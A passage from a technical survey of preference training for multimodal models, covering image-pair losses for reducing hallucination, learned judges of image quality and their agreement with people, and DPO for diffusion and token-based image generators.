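The paper also argues from these results that the loss can matter more than the amount of data. The better evidence for this is that when Wang and colleagues varied the number of pairs used to train Bunny, mDPO improved with more data and ordinary DPO did not. The paper also compares Bunny, which scored 2.96 with mDPO and 10,000 pairs, with Qwen-VL-Chat, a larger LVLM that scored 3.01 after other researchers trained it with DPO on all 80,000 Silkie pairs. This evidence is weaker because Qwen-VL-Chat had scored 2.89 before that training, so its final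 score is a poor measure of what the pairs contributed.

### Choosing a better rejected image

A model may learn to recognise crops because they look unlike ordinary photographs. *RE-ALIGN* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using a real photograph that resembles the original. It starts with an answer from a strong LVLM and blanks out the words for objects, attributes and relations. It then searches the training set for a similar image and has a model fill in the blanks using that image. If the completed text differs enough from the original answer, it becomes the rejected answer, and the retrieved photograph becomes the rejected image. One search therefore supplies both an answer pair and an input-image pair, and the errors are ones a model might naturally make.

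Xing and colleagues trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B on the same data with and without the input-image loss. Its score on POPE's random version was 88.14 before training, 88.18 after training on the answer pairs alone and 88.65 with the input-image loss added. On the adversarial version, which asks about objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, adding the loss slightly lowered the score, from 85.23 to 85.16. The newer LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B gained more, rising from 88.93 to 90.55 on the random version. The results may be modest because the method doesn't guarantee that the chosen answer is false for the retrieved image. A similar photograph can also contain a white car, for example.

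A synthetic image can provide that guarantee for one object at a time. In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use an object detector to find and mask an object, such as the sink in a bathroom, repeating this until the detector no longer finds one. They then ask the LVLM for ten descriptions of the edited image and keep the image if at least five mention the missing sink. The remaining images have settings that mislead that particular model. Other common examples are waterfronts without boats and railway tracks without trains.

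The paper presents these images as counterfactuals, but its main method compares two answers about the edited image, not two images. Both answers begin with the same text, then the chosen one describes only what is there and the rejected one mentions something that is not. This addresses the plausibility problem because a model that relies on what bathrooms usually contain will now prefer the wrong answer. On Object HalBench, the share of LLaVA-v1.5-7B's descriptions with hallucinated objects fell from 52.7% to 4.0%. It fell only to 9.3% when the researchers masked objects at random, without checking which ones the model would hallucinate.

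They also built a benchmark of about 800 edited images, on which LLaVA-v1.5-7B mentioned the missing object in 68.6% of its descriptions before training and 18.8% afterwards. The test favours the method because the same masking procedure produced both its images and the training images, although from different photographs. When asked directly whether the object was there, the 13-billion-parameter version still answered "yes" 43.8% of the time, compared with 39.4% for Re-Align.

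In a further experiment, Yang, Guo and colleagues used the original and edited photographs as true input-image pairs. They added these to SENTINEL, an existing set of answer pairs that differ by a single sentence. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 5.5% with SENTINEL alone to 1.5%, and mentions of the missing object on their own benchmark fell from 38.8% to 8.6%. But the model scored 0.4 to 1.4 points lower on four general tests.

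Their explanation for the losses also applies to mDPO. Suppose the chosen answer describes a mirror, a towel and a sink, and the rejected image lacks only the sink. mDPO's training loss makes the entire answer less likely with that image, including the correct statements about the mirror and towel. A model can reduce this penalty by saying less, which would also explain Bunny's lower coverage. The HII-DPO results include only AMBER's hallucination measures, not its coverage score, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from shorter descriptions.

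### Two real images with opposite answers

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, use real images on both sides and make sure the correct answer differs between them. They study pathology, where the input is a digital scan of a whole tissue slide. In a preliminary test on 129 slides, they asked 17 models about cancer in lymph nodes, showing them a blank image, the whole slide or only the lesion an expert had marked. Most models gave the same answers in all three conditions.

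For Pair-DPO, they take one question, such as "Is necrosis present?", and two slides from different patients. One patient's report records necrosis and the other's rules it out. The slides show the same type of cancer and come from the same hospital or institution, so the model cannot use differences in staining or scanners between sites as a clue. The loss has two halves:

L(pair) = ½ L("present"; slide A over slide B) + ½ L("absent"; slide B over slide A)

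Each half has the form of the input-image loss. Anything the model learns from the question, the cancer type or the site raises both implicit rewards equally, so it cancels out. The model can still use information about how common necrosis is, but doing so does not lower this loss.

Zhang and colleagues calculate an evidence score by multiplying the model's accuracy by the share of the possible improvement over a blank image that the real image provides. Their final model, PairSlide, answered 67.35% of a harder set of questions correctly with the slide and 57.76% with a blank image. The slide therefore provided 23% of the improvement needed to reach 100%, for an evidence score of 15.29. The abstract compares this with 2.81 for the "best published model", but that model had not been trained on the new dataset. Their own model scored 12.55 when trained on the same data for the same number of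 steps without a preference loss, and mDPO scored 13.94. Pair-DPO's advantage is therefore about 1.4 to 2.7 points, and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

The difference is clearer in how much the model's answer probabilities change when one slide replaces the other. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average change was 0.084 without a preference loss, 0.090 with mDPO and 0.108 with Pair-DPO. When the researchers trained only on pairs, Pair-DPO reached 0.190, while mDPO fell to 0.067, slightly below the starting point of 0.072. In this version of mDPO, the rejected slide is the original with relevant pieces of tissue removed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model learned only to spot the gaps.

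Even 0.190 is a small change when the finding has reversed. The labels explain part of this, because a report covers the patient's whole specimen but a slide shows only one section, so a slide from a patient with necrosis may show no necrosis.

### When the ignored context is a caption

Some training sets give the model a correct partial description of the image as well as the image itself. Ko and colleagues found "context blindness" in DPO, meaning that the model makes too little use of this description. They measure it by the contextual preference gain, which is the preference margin with the description minus the margin without it. The gain was close to zero for DPO and two of its variants, and models with a higher gain hallucinated less.

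Their remedy, C²-DPO, adds two terms to the DPO loss:

L = L(DPO, with description) − λ₁ log σ(gain) + λ₂ L(DPO, without description)

The second term rewards a larger margin when the description is present. The third keeps the chosen answer ahead when the description is absent. Otherwise, the model could increase the gain by getting worse without the description. Both weights are between 0.3 and 0.5.

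Ko and colleagues also trained on the SENTINEL pairs. Before training, 16.1% of Qwen2-VL-2B's responses on Object HalBench contained hallucinations. DPO reduced this to 6.0% without the descriptions and 2.5% with them, and C²-DPO reduced it to 1.6%. The paper presents the drop from 2.5% to 1.6% as a 36% reduction, but it would amount to about three responses on the 300 images that Wang and colleagues used for this benchmark. Adding the descriptions to DPO helped more, even though the resulting model was "blind" to them by this measure. A description can evidently affect what a model learns without changing its margins much afterwards.

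The same loss can target the image directly if the comparison removes the picture instead of the description. The gain then measures how much training has increased the image's contribution to the preference, which is the second bracket in the equation from *PEA-DPO*. This version also reached 1.6% on Object HalBench, but it did worse on AMBER, where 18.2% of its responses contained hallucinations, compared with 16.1% for the version that removed the description and 17.5% for DPO with descriptions. Ko and colleagues suggest that the picture is too important to remove, since the answers are supposed to describe it.

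### Beyond hallucination tests

Wang and colleagues tested mDPO only on hallucination benchmarks and acknowledge that these cover a limited range of tasks. The evidence on general question answering is contradictory. Xing and colleagues report that Re-Align raised LLaVA-v1.5-7B's score on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, from 58.18 to 58.55. When Yang, Guo and colleagues tested Re-Align on the same base model, using released weights or data, they got 48.0. They measured 47.3 for mDPO and 58.2 for the base model. A difference in set-up could explain the gap between the two Re-Align results, but neither paper resolves it. Xing and colleagues also concede that models trained with their method sometimes do worse than the original model on general tasks.

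Other results suggest that large drops in benchmark scores are avoidable. The input-image version of HII-DPO scored 57.5 on TextVQA. On ScienceQA it scored 67.9, above the original model's 66.8 but below SENTINEL alone, which scored 69.2. C²-DPO left LLaVA's TextVQA score at 58.2 and had almost no effect on ScienceQA compared with DPO on the same data. In these experiments, the added loss terms reduced hallucinations without making the models better at answering questions in general.

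The best evidence of a wider benefit comes from NaturalBench, a set of everyday photographs in which the same question has different correct answers for two images. Zhang and colleagues applied Pair-DPO to eight LVLMs and tested them on 1,182 pairs of unseen images. Each pair is grouped with two questions, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly for both images, so a model that ignores the images scores zero. Supervised training on the same pairs used for Pair-DPO raised group accuracy by 5 to 10 points. Pair-DPO added a further 0.06 to 4.28 points, with the largest gains for the two older LLaVA models. The recent Qwen3-VL-8B scored 30.3% before training, 38.9% after supervised training and 39.8% with Pair-DPO. For seven of the eight models, a retrieved-image loss like Re-Align's did worse than supervised training, which supports the idea that the correct answer needs to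 change with the image.

These results show that the loss works on photographs as well as pathology slides, but not that a model trained this way improves at other tasks, because the training and test pairs have the same format. *MCM-DPO* (2025) also uses input-image pairs, in its case for alt text, the short descriptions that accompany images on web pages. It adds pairs in which only the surrounding context differs, because good alt text should not repeat what the page already says.

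Preference training can also teach a model to rely less on images. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DPO on 1,834 pairs in which the chosen answer was the original fact and the rejected answer came from a misleading image. Before training, the model mostly followed whichever came second, the image or the text. DPO slightly reduced its reliance on the image when the image came second, but made it favour the text even more when the text came second. The image was wrong in every training pair, so the model could lower the loss by discounting images without learning when they are reliable.

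## Can a model learn which of two images people prefer?

Models can learn which of two images people prefer, but only moderately well. In the newest comparisons, the best judge models agree with people on about 74% of difficult pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge model has to predict taste as well as check facts, unlike a model that answers questions about a picture.

### Scores and written verdicts

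The older judges, such as PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, score each image separately and pick the one with the higher score. They build on CLIP or a similar model. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, trained so that a picture and its caption produce similar vectors. This similarity roughly measures how well an image fits a prompt, and fine-tuning on human choices turns it into a measure of what people like.

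The usual training loss is

L(judge) = −log σ( r(x⁺, c) − r(x⁻, c) )

where *c* is the prompt, x⁺ is the image that people chose and x⁻ is the other one. This is the same Bradley-Terry formula from which DPO starts. The difference is that *r* is now the network's actual output, so training needs no reference model and no implicit reward.

HPSv3 (2025) uses this loss with an LVLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in place of CLIP. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes both HPSv3 and PickScore as Bradley-Terry models, though some papers class "Bradley-Terry" judges such as HPSv3 separately from PickScore. PickScore learned from about 500,000 choices by visitors to a public website, while HPSv3 learned from about a million choices made under guidelines that covered both beauty and faithfulness to the prompt. According to *Arena-T2I Hard*, PickScore's scores reflect aesthetic appeal far more than fine details of the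 prompt. Datasets keep growing, and *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a scorer trained on about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators.

Other judges are LVLMs that receive the prompt and both images, compare the images in writing and name a winner. General-purpose models such as Gemini can do this from instructions alone, and some groups train smaller models for it. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge that first writes a list of criteria for the prompt, with weights that add up to 1, and then gives each image 0 to 4 points on every criterion. For the prompt "a white car beside a red motorcycle", it might give the colours a weight of 0.6 and realism a weight of 0.4. An image with 4 points for colour and 2 for realism would then score 3.2 and beat an image with 2 for colour and 4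 for realism, which would score 2.8.

A written verdict can adapt to the prompt, and a reader can inspect it, although Kan and colleagues warn that the criteria are not guaranteed to explain the decision. It also takes more computation, since ranking nine images takes nine scores, but comparing every pair takes 36 verdicts. Writing out reasons does not always make a judge more accurate. *RationalRewards* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter judge that explains itself beat every open scorer on three benchmarks. But in *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers nine tasks with text, images, video, audio and 3D, the scoring version averaged 73.7% and the reasoning version 69.7%.

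### How often judges agree with people

The hardest recent test is MMRB2, which Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*. They collected pairs of images from current generators, ran nine LVLM judges on each pair, and dropped a pair as too easy if at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three paid annotators then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale, and the researchers removed pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely or showed no clear favourite. About half of the rated pairs remained, and 1,000 of these test text-to-image generation.

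Kan and colleagues published the most complete recent comparison in August 2026. It also includes GenAI-Bench, an older set of about 1,700 pairs, and a subset of those pairs whose labels three experts all confirmed.

| Judge | Output | MMRB2 | GenAI-Bench | GenAI-Bench, confirmed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Verdict | 74.4% | 73.9% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Verdict | 72.7% | 66.2% | 77.0% |
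| RubricRM-9B | Verdict | 72.0% | 74.1% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Verdict | 70.8% | 65.8% | 75.3% |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-8B | Verdict | 69.2% | 73.4% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Verdict | 67.5% | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| HPSv3 | Score | 60.2% | 70.9% | 81.0% |
| PickScore | Score | 57.6% | 70.0% | 79.2% |

The ranking of judges depends heavily on the benchmark. HPSv3 beats GPT-5.4 by nearly 7 points on GenAI-Bench but loses to it by more than 7 on MMRB2. Hu and colleagues suggest that several trained judges learned from images made by older generators and are less accurate on newer images. This would explain why the specialised scorers do well on GenAI-Bench, the older benchmark, and poorly on MMRB2.

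Some of the judges' errors on GenAI-Bench come from the benchmark itself, in which Kan and colleagues found mismatched images and wrong labels. Every judge in the table scores about 9 to 11 points higher on the subset with unanimously confirmed labels. That rise overstates the effect of bad labels, though, because requiring unanimity also removes pairs on which reasonable people disagree.

Selection also affects the MMRB2 results. Annotators agreed with each other on 95.3% of its image pairs, compared with a judge's score of 74.4%, but the researchers had removed pairs that divided people and pairs that judges found easy. On an ordinary mixture of images, people would agree less often and judges would probably do better. The gap is still real, since people found these 1,000 pairs clear and the best judge got a quarter of them wrong. It was no smaller in August than in January, when Hu and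 colleagues measured 74.4% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro.

Judges have more trouble with subtle differences. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs when the two images came from different generators, but on only 70.4% when both came from the same one. Taking the majority of several verdicts hardly helps. Across the benchmark's four tasks, using nine verdicts raised the accuracy of the GPT and Gemini models by about a point and did not help the Qwen3-VL models, so most of the errors are not random.

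Comparing the images directly seems to help. *VIEScore2* (2026) tested LVLMs on the same 1,000 pairs, but had them score each image separately. Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with people on 56.6% of pairs this way, compared with 59.4% and 61.2% in two studies that had it compare the images side by side. The newer GPT-5.6-terra reached 61.4% with separate scores. Researchers already use stronger models. *Draw and Tell* (November 2026) uses Claude Opus 5.5 to compare images, and none of these benchmark results covers that model.

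A judge that compares two images may also favour whichever comes first. Hu and colleagues therefore present each pair in both orders and count both verdicts, so a judge that always picks the first image gets exactly 50%. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) also averages over both orders, while *Draw and Tell* puts each model's image on a random side and starts a fresh session for every pair. These precautions cancel the bias on average but don't remove it from individual verdicts. A judge that recognises the better image in 40% of pairs whatever the order, and picks the first image in the rest, would score 70%, about the same as several judges in the table, even though its verdict on most pairs depended on the order alone. Judges that score images one at a time cannot have this problem.

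### Training the verdict with DPO

DPO can train a judge that writes its verdicts, because two verdicts on the same images form an answer pair. Wang, Zang and colleagues trained the judge UnifiedReward-Flex this way in *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (February 2026). They started from UnifiedReward-Think, an LVLM that already wrote verdicts using a fixed list of criteria, and collected 50,000 image pairs and 50,000 video pairs with human labels.

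In the supervised stage, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote example verdicts for 45,000 pairs of each kind, and the judge learned to reproduce them. Every verdict on images covers accuracy, image quality and aesthetics, with detailed criteria chosen to suit the prompt. The judge can also add a heading, as it did with "Narrative & Interaction" for a picture of a child healing a wounded kirin, a mythical animal, because the prompt describes an event and not just two figures.

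That left about 5,000 pairs of each kind for DPO. For each of them, the researchers sampled two verdicts from the judge and compared the named winners with the human label:

| First verdict | Second verdict | What DPO trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The first is chosen, the second rejected |
| Wrong | Right | The second is chosen, the first rejected |
| Right | Right | GPT-5.2 picks the better reasoning, and people check its choice |
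| Wrong | Wrong | Nothing; the pair is discarded |

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for a young woman in a suit in front of a board of share prices, on the left of the picture, with soft, even light on her face and a visible smile. In image 1 she is on the left and smiling. In image 2 she is on the right, with a neutral expression and her face in shadow. The judge gives image 1 nine points to one for framing, and eight to two for both expression and lighting. Image 2 wins six to four on both skin texture and the balance of the composition. Image 1 wins all three headings and the overall verdict.

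Suppose people also preferred image 1. If a second sampled verdict gives more weight to the skin and the composition and names image 2, DPO treats the first verdict as chosen and the second as rejected. If the second verdict also names image 1 but barely mentions the smile or the framing, both are right, and GPT-5.2 would probably choose the first for its closer reading of the prompt. If both name image 2, both are wrong, and the researchers discard the pair.

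Training uses the standard DPO loss, with β at 0.1 and the judge from the supervised stage as the reference model. The partition functions cancel, as the derivation requires, because the prompt and both images are the same for the two texts. The judge wrote both texts itself, which avoids training on expert answers that it would almost never produce. However, DPO gets no examples from pairs on which both verdicts were wrong, and these are likely to include the cases that the judge most needs to learn.

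| | GenAI-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward-Think (starting point) | 72.3% | 66.0% |
| After the supervised stage | 71.5% | 67.5% |
| After DPO, without pairs of two right verdicts | 72.0% | 68.4% |
| After DPO with all pairs | 73.4% | 69.2% |

DPO added 1.9 points on GenAI-Bench and 1.7 on MMRB2. These gains are small. On a benchmark of 1,000 pairs, 1.7 points is 17 pairs, and an accuracy near 69% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Accuracy also rose on the two video benchmarks, from 79.4% to 82.5% and from 69.1% to 72.0%, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But the experiment compares DPO with stopping after the supervised stage, so it doesn't show what further supervised training on the remaining 10,000 pairs would have achieved.

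Most of the gain on GenAI-Bench, and about half the gain on MMRB2, came from pairs in which both verdicts were correct. The judge cannot learn which image won from such a pair, because both texts give the same answer. Wang, Zang and colleagues conclude that better reasoning leads to better decisions. They may be right, but leaving those pairs out also reduced the training data, and the ablation does not separate the effect of better reasoning from the effect of more data.

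Reinforcement learning gave RubricRM a gain of similar size. In the experiments by Kan and colleagues, supervised training raised a 9-billion-parameter model from 66.9% to 70.3% on MMRB2, and GRPO then raised it to 72.0%. In both projects, the last stage refined a model that had already been trained. Most of RubricRM's gain came from learning from verdicts written by a stronger model that had been given the human label. The same untrained model scores 66.3% in the paper's main comparison, rather than 66.9%, so differences of about half a point mean little.

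### What a judge learns from other tasks

If judging pictures and judging answers about pictures draw on the same skills, training on one should help with the other. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, the paper on UnifiedReward, an earlier judge in the same series. They trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B on about 236,000 examples covering image and video "understanding", where the judge assesses text answers about an image or video, and image and video "generation", where it assesses images or videos made from a prompt. In some examples the judge gives a score, and in others it picks a winner in a fixed form such as "image 1 is better than image 2".

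The researchers also trained a separate judge on each area and tested all of them on all four.

| Training data | Image understanding | Video understanding | Image generation | Video generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 48.2% | 53.2% | 50.2% |
| Image understanding | 47.4% | 61.5% | 61.8% | 52.5% |
| Video understanding | 40.2% | 74.2% | 57.5% | 57.8% |
| Image generation | 41.0% | 55.8% | 64.0% | 55.2% |
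| Video generation | 36.0% | 62.7% | 60.2% | 62.4% |
| The tested area only, for as many steps as the joint judge | 49.0% | 75.5% | 65.0% | 63.1% |
| All four areas | 66.1% | 84.0% | 70.9% | 79.3% |

A judge trained only on text answers about images scored 61.8% at choosing between generated images, up from 53.2% before training. A judge trained directly on that task scored 64.0%, so training on text answers gave about four-fifths of the improvement without using any judged image pairs. On generated videos, it gave only about a fifth of the improvement, raising the score from 50.2% to 52.5%, compared with 62.4% for direct training.

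Part of the apparently strong transfer between judging answers and judging images may come from the model learning what a verdict is. Before training, it was right on only 29.6% of the image-understanding pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must either have failed to give usable verdicts or have systematically preferred the worse answer. Any of the four kinds of training could have fixed such a problem. Even after training on image understanding, the judge scored only 47.4% in that area, slightly below chance, so it is hard to argue that a skill at assessing answers transferred to judging images.

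The judge trained on all four areas beat every specialist, and longer training does not explain its lead. When the researchers repeated each specialist's data to match the joint judge's number of training steps, the specialists' scores rose by only 0.7 to 1.6 points. But this gave the specialists no new examples, so a fairer test of whether mixing areas helps would compare the joint judge with a specialist trained on 236,000 different examples from its own area.

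Another experiment in the paper gives better evidence that mixing helps. A judge trained on 40,000 examples, 10,000 from each area, scored 58.1% on image understanding, while the specialist trained on 50,000 examples from that area alone scored 47.4%. On generated images, the mixed judge scored 62.1%, slightly below the specialist's 64.0%, though the specialist had trained on about 69,000 examples.

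Preferences from one area can help with another, but they can also lower accuracy there if they make up too much of the mixture. When Wang, Zang and colleagues kept video generation at 10,000 examples and tripled the data for the other three areas, accuracy on generated images rose from 62.1% to 66.0%, but accuracy on generated videos fell from 71.5% to 69.8%. Raising video generation to 30,000 examples as well brought video accuracy to 72.9%.

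The video-generation column in the table needs a correction. The paper labels it GenAI-Bench, but the scores of 50.2%, 62.4% and 79.3% appear elsewhere in the paper as results on VideoGen-RewardBench. The corresponding scores on GenAI-Bench are 51.4%, 69.4% and 77.2%. The joint judge still beats the specialist there, but by a much smaller margin.

All these judges were trained by supervised fine-tuning on the correct verdict. The project used DPO only later, to train other models on pairs labelled by the finished judge. The experiment is therefore evidence about how far learned visual preferences transfer, but it did not test whether DPO makes them transfer better or worse than another method would.

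### What preference training can damage

Learning what people like can also make a model worse at recognising what is in a picture. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*. They gave judges a single image with two descriptions, one correct and one wrong, and checked which scored higher. Using the same image for both descriptions prevents beauty from influencing the result.

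CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 scored close to chance on several of these tests. On WhatsUp, which tests where objects are in relation to each other, they scored between 48.9% and 52.0%. HPSv3 scored 85.9%, but the LVLM it was trained from had scored 97.0%. Su and colleagues tested that LVLM without any preference training by asking it whether the picture was a good image of the description and using the probability of "Yes" as the score. Preference training raised agreement with human choices on another dataset, ImageRewardDB, from 56.6% to 66.8%, but cut accuracy on Winoground, where the two descriptions contain the same words in a different order, from 83.4% to 66.9%.

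The training pairs offer an explanation. Split the judge's score into a part *a* that depends only on the image, such as its general attractiveness, and a part *f* that depends on how well the image fits the prompt:

r(x, c) = a(x) + f(x, c)

For an ordinary judged image pair, the loss depends on

[ a(x⁺) − a(x⁻) ] + [ f(x⁺, c) − f(x⁻, c) ]

and the judge can lower it through the first bracket alone. This is the same kind of shortcut that lets an LVLM learn an answer pair from the text without using the image. Here the judge can learn that sharp, well-lit pictures win without checking the colour of the car.

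Su and colleagues therefore added pairs with one image and two prompts. The term a(x) is the same for both prompts, so it cancels and leaves only f(x, c⁺) − f(x, c⁻). They made about 37,000 of these pairs from existing datasets, for example by swapping the colours of two objects in a caption or changing a count by one. They then mixed them with about 120,000 human choices between images. The resulting 2-billion-parameter judge scored 66.3% on ImageRewardDB, almost level with HPSv3, and kept much more of its visual understanding than the other preference-trained judges.

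Updating fewer of the model's weights preserved only a little more visual understanding and lowered agreement with human choices. Training the probability of "Yes" directly, without a new output layer for the score, preserved most of the understanding but lowered agreement by about 2 points. Some of the loss of understanding may therefore come from how the judge outputs its preference, as well as from the preferences themselves.

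These results are compatible with the gains in the UnifiedReward experiment, where training on generated images raised the image-understanding score from 29.6% to 41.0%. That model started far below chance and could improve just by learning to give verdicts, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B already understood images well and so had more room to get worse.

### One preference or many?

A model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss gives each image a single reward that is the same for everyone. If 70 out of 100 people prefer the first of two images, the model can do no better than pick the first, and it will be wrong about the other 30 people. This limit is hard to see in most datasets because they have too few opinions on each image to distinguish differences in taste from mistakes. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) compares datasets and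 reports one rating per image for ImageRewardDB and about two for Pick-a-Pic.

One study collected 15 ratings for each of about 5,000 images from recent generators, 70,000 in total. The ratings show which of two images each person rated higher and which had the higher average. HPSv3 correctly predicted the average order for 67.7% of pairs and an individual's order for 64.3%. The study's own model also uses a person's age, gender and other details. For a new person, it uses a few images they have already rated, along with data from people with similar taste. It correctly predicted individual choices for 66.3% of pairs, only 2 percentage points better than a judge that had no information about the person.

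Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit in *Personalize at Test Time*. Their evaluator rates every image on 50 shared dimensions, which summarise more than 500 attributes such as colour palette, art style and mood. Each person *u* then has a set of weights:

r(u, x, c) = λ(u) · s(x, c), with λ(u) = G + b(u)

Here *s* is the list of 50 ratings, *G* is a set of weights common to everyone and *b* is the person's deviation from *G*. Only *b* has to be learned from that person's own choices, and a penalty keeps the deviation small unless the choices support a larger one. In a test on 631 Pick-a-Pic users, personal weights predicted 77.1% of unseen choices by people with 31 to 60 training pairs, compared with 69.3% for a single set of weights for everyone.

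The two studies differ in ways that could explain why one gained 8 points and the other 2. Maerten and colleagues tested their model on people absent from the training data, and derived the pairs from ratings of images shown one at a time. Bai and colleagues had dozens of direct choices from each person, and also used those choices to help tune the shared dimensions. Even without that tuning, personal weights reached 74.7%, compared with 65.1% for shared weights. People's tastes clearly differ enough for personalisation to improve a judge's predictions, provided it has enough of each person's choices.

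UnifiedReward-Flex does not address this, although its paper calls it a "personalized" judge. It adapts its criteria to the prompt and the images but receives no information about the viewer, so it applies the same criteria for any two people who enter the same prompt and compare the same images.

*A Dataset for Dynamic Human Preferences for Vision Language Models* (Gao, Hadfield-Menell and Ma, 2026) tests whether LVLMs can apply a preference that a person states in the question. Each item has an image, a stated preference, a question and four possible actions. A preference might be about whether to arrange books on a shelf by colour or by title. Five people answered every item, and the researchers kept only the items with a majority answer, which left 76 ordinary items and 36 whose answers refer to labelled boxes drawn on the image.

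GPT-5 mini chose the majority's answer on 94.7% of the ordinary items and 88.9% of the items with boxes. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 89.5% and 75.0%. Guessing would score 25%. Unusual preferences were no harder than common ones. On the items with boxes, GPT-5 mini got all 20 unusual cases right and 12 of the 16 common ones, perhaps because the unusual preferences were more detailed and pointed more clearly to one answer. The dataset is small, and GPT-5 mini also wrote the items, which may have helped it.

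These scores are much higher than those on MMRB2, but the task is easier because the model is told the preference and only has to apply it to one image. A judge of image pairs has to infer what people like. *Omni-Reward* combines the two tasks by giving the judge a preference in free text along with the outputs to compare. The right verdict can then change with the stated preference even when the images stay the same, so a single fixed label for each pair is not enough.

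## What happens when the chosen and rejected items are generated images?

Training on pairs of generated images can make an image generator follow prompts more closely and produce images that judge models rate more highly. The right loss depends on how the generator makes an image. Some generators generate an image as a sequence of tokens, as a language model does with text, and can use the ordinary DPO loss. Most experiments use diffusion models, which need a different loss because nobody can compute the probability that a diffusion model will produce a particular image.

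### A loss for diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, a program mixes an image *x* with random noise ε:

x(t) = α(t) x + σ(t) ε

The noise level *t* determines how much noise covers the image. The model receives the noisy image and the prompt *c*, and predicts the noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step.

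Countless sequences of half-finished pictures can lead to the same final image. The image's probability is a sum over all of them, which is impossible to calculate. Bram Wallace and colleagues got round this in 2023 with Diffusion-DPO. They applied DPO to the whole sequence of steps and approximated the result with something every diffusion model already provides, its error in predicting the noise. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ViPO*, set out the approximation and the loss that follows from it. Let E(x) be the squared difference between the noise added to an image and the noise that the model in training predicts, and let E₀(x) be the reference model's error on the same noisy image. Then

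L(diffusion) = −log σ( −B × { [ E(x⁺) − E₀(x⁺) ] − [ E(x⁻) − E₀(x⁻) ] } )

The first bracket is negative if the model restores the chosen image better than the reference does. The second bracket makes the same comparison for the rejected image. The minus sign before *B* turns a fall in error into a higher implicit reward, so the loss falls when the model improves more on the chosen image than on the rejected one. *B* combines β, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. Each training step uses one random noise level for both images.

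*B* has to be large because the errors change very little. *Bridging SFT and DPO for Diffusion Model Alignment with Self-Sampling Preference Optimization* (2024) gives Diffusion-DPO's setting as 2,000. Suppose both models start with an error of 0.1000 on each image. If training lowers the error on the chosen image to 0.0998 and raises the error on the rejected image to 0.1001, the margin is 2,000 × 0.0003 = 0.6, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.44. But the margin is also 0.6 if the errors rise to 0.1005 and 0.1008, so with Diffusion-DPO, as with DPO on text, the loss can fall while the model gets worse at producing both the chosen and the rejected item.

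Unlike input-image pairs, output-image pairs let the partition functions cancel, because both images answer the same prompt.

Many newer generators use flow matching, in which the model predicts the direction from the image to the noise instead of the noise itself. The usual generation process has no randomness between steps, so DPO has no step-by-step probabilities to compare. *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites this process as an equivalent random one and derives a loss of the same form, with errors in the predicted direction replacing errors in the predicted noise.

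### Images made of tokens

Other generators avoid the problem by turning an image into discrete tokens. Janus-Pro, an open model that answers questions about images and generates them, divides each image into a grid of 24 by 24 cells and represents each cell with one of 16,384 codes. The image is then a sequence of 576 tokens, like text, so the standard DPO loss applies without approximation.

*Emu3* (2024) was an early demonstration of DPO on generated images. Its developers generated eight to ten images for each prompt and had three people rate each set for visual appeal and faithfulness to the prompt. The highest-scoring image became the chosen item and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. They trained on the tokens the model had originally generated, because converting a finished image back into tokens can change them. They also added a supervised term to the DPO loss.

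### Pick-a-Pic and what replaced it

Wallace and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an open generator, on the Pick-a-Pic dataset. They removed ties, which made up about 12% of the dataset, leaving 851,293 pairs. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* reports that the trained model's images were more visually appealing and more faithful to the prompt than those from either the original SDXL or a larger version with an extra refinement stage. A variant trained on labels from an AI model did about as well.

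Later measurements suggest that the benefit of the rejected images depends on the generator. Li, Xu and colleagues compared Diffusion-DPO with SFT on SDXL and on the older and weaker Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5). These are the average scores that two judge models gave to images for Pick-a-Pic's test prompts:

| | SD1.5, PickScore | SD1.5, HPSv3 | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
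| Before training | 0.2075 | 3.71 | 0.2229 | 6.66 |
| SFT | 0.2137 | 4.73 | 0.2171 | 6.01 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2119 | 4.38 | 0.2271 | 7.16 |
| Linear-DPO | 0.2177 | 5.25 | 0.2283 | 7.16 |

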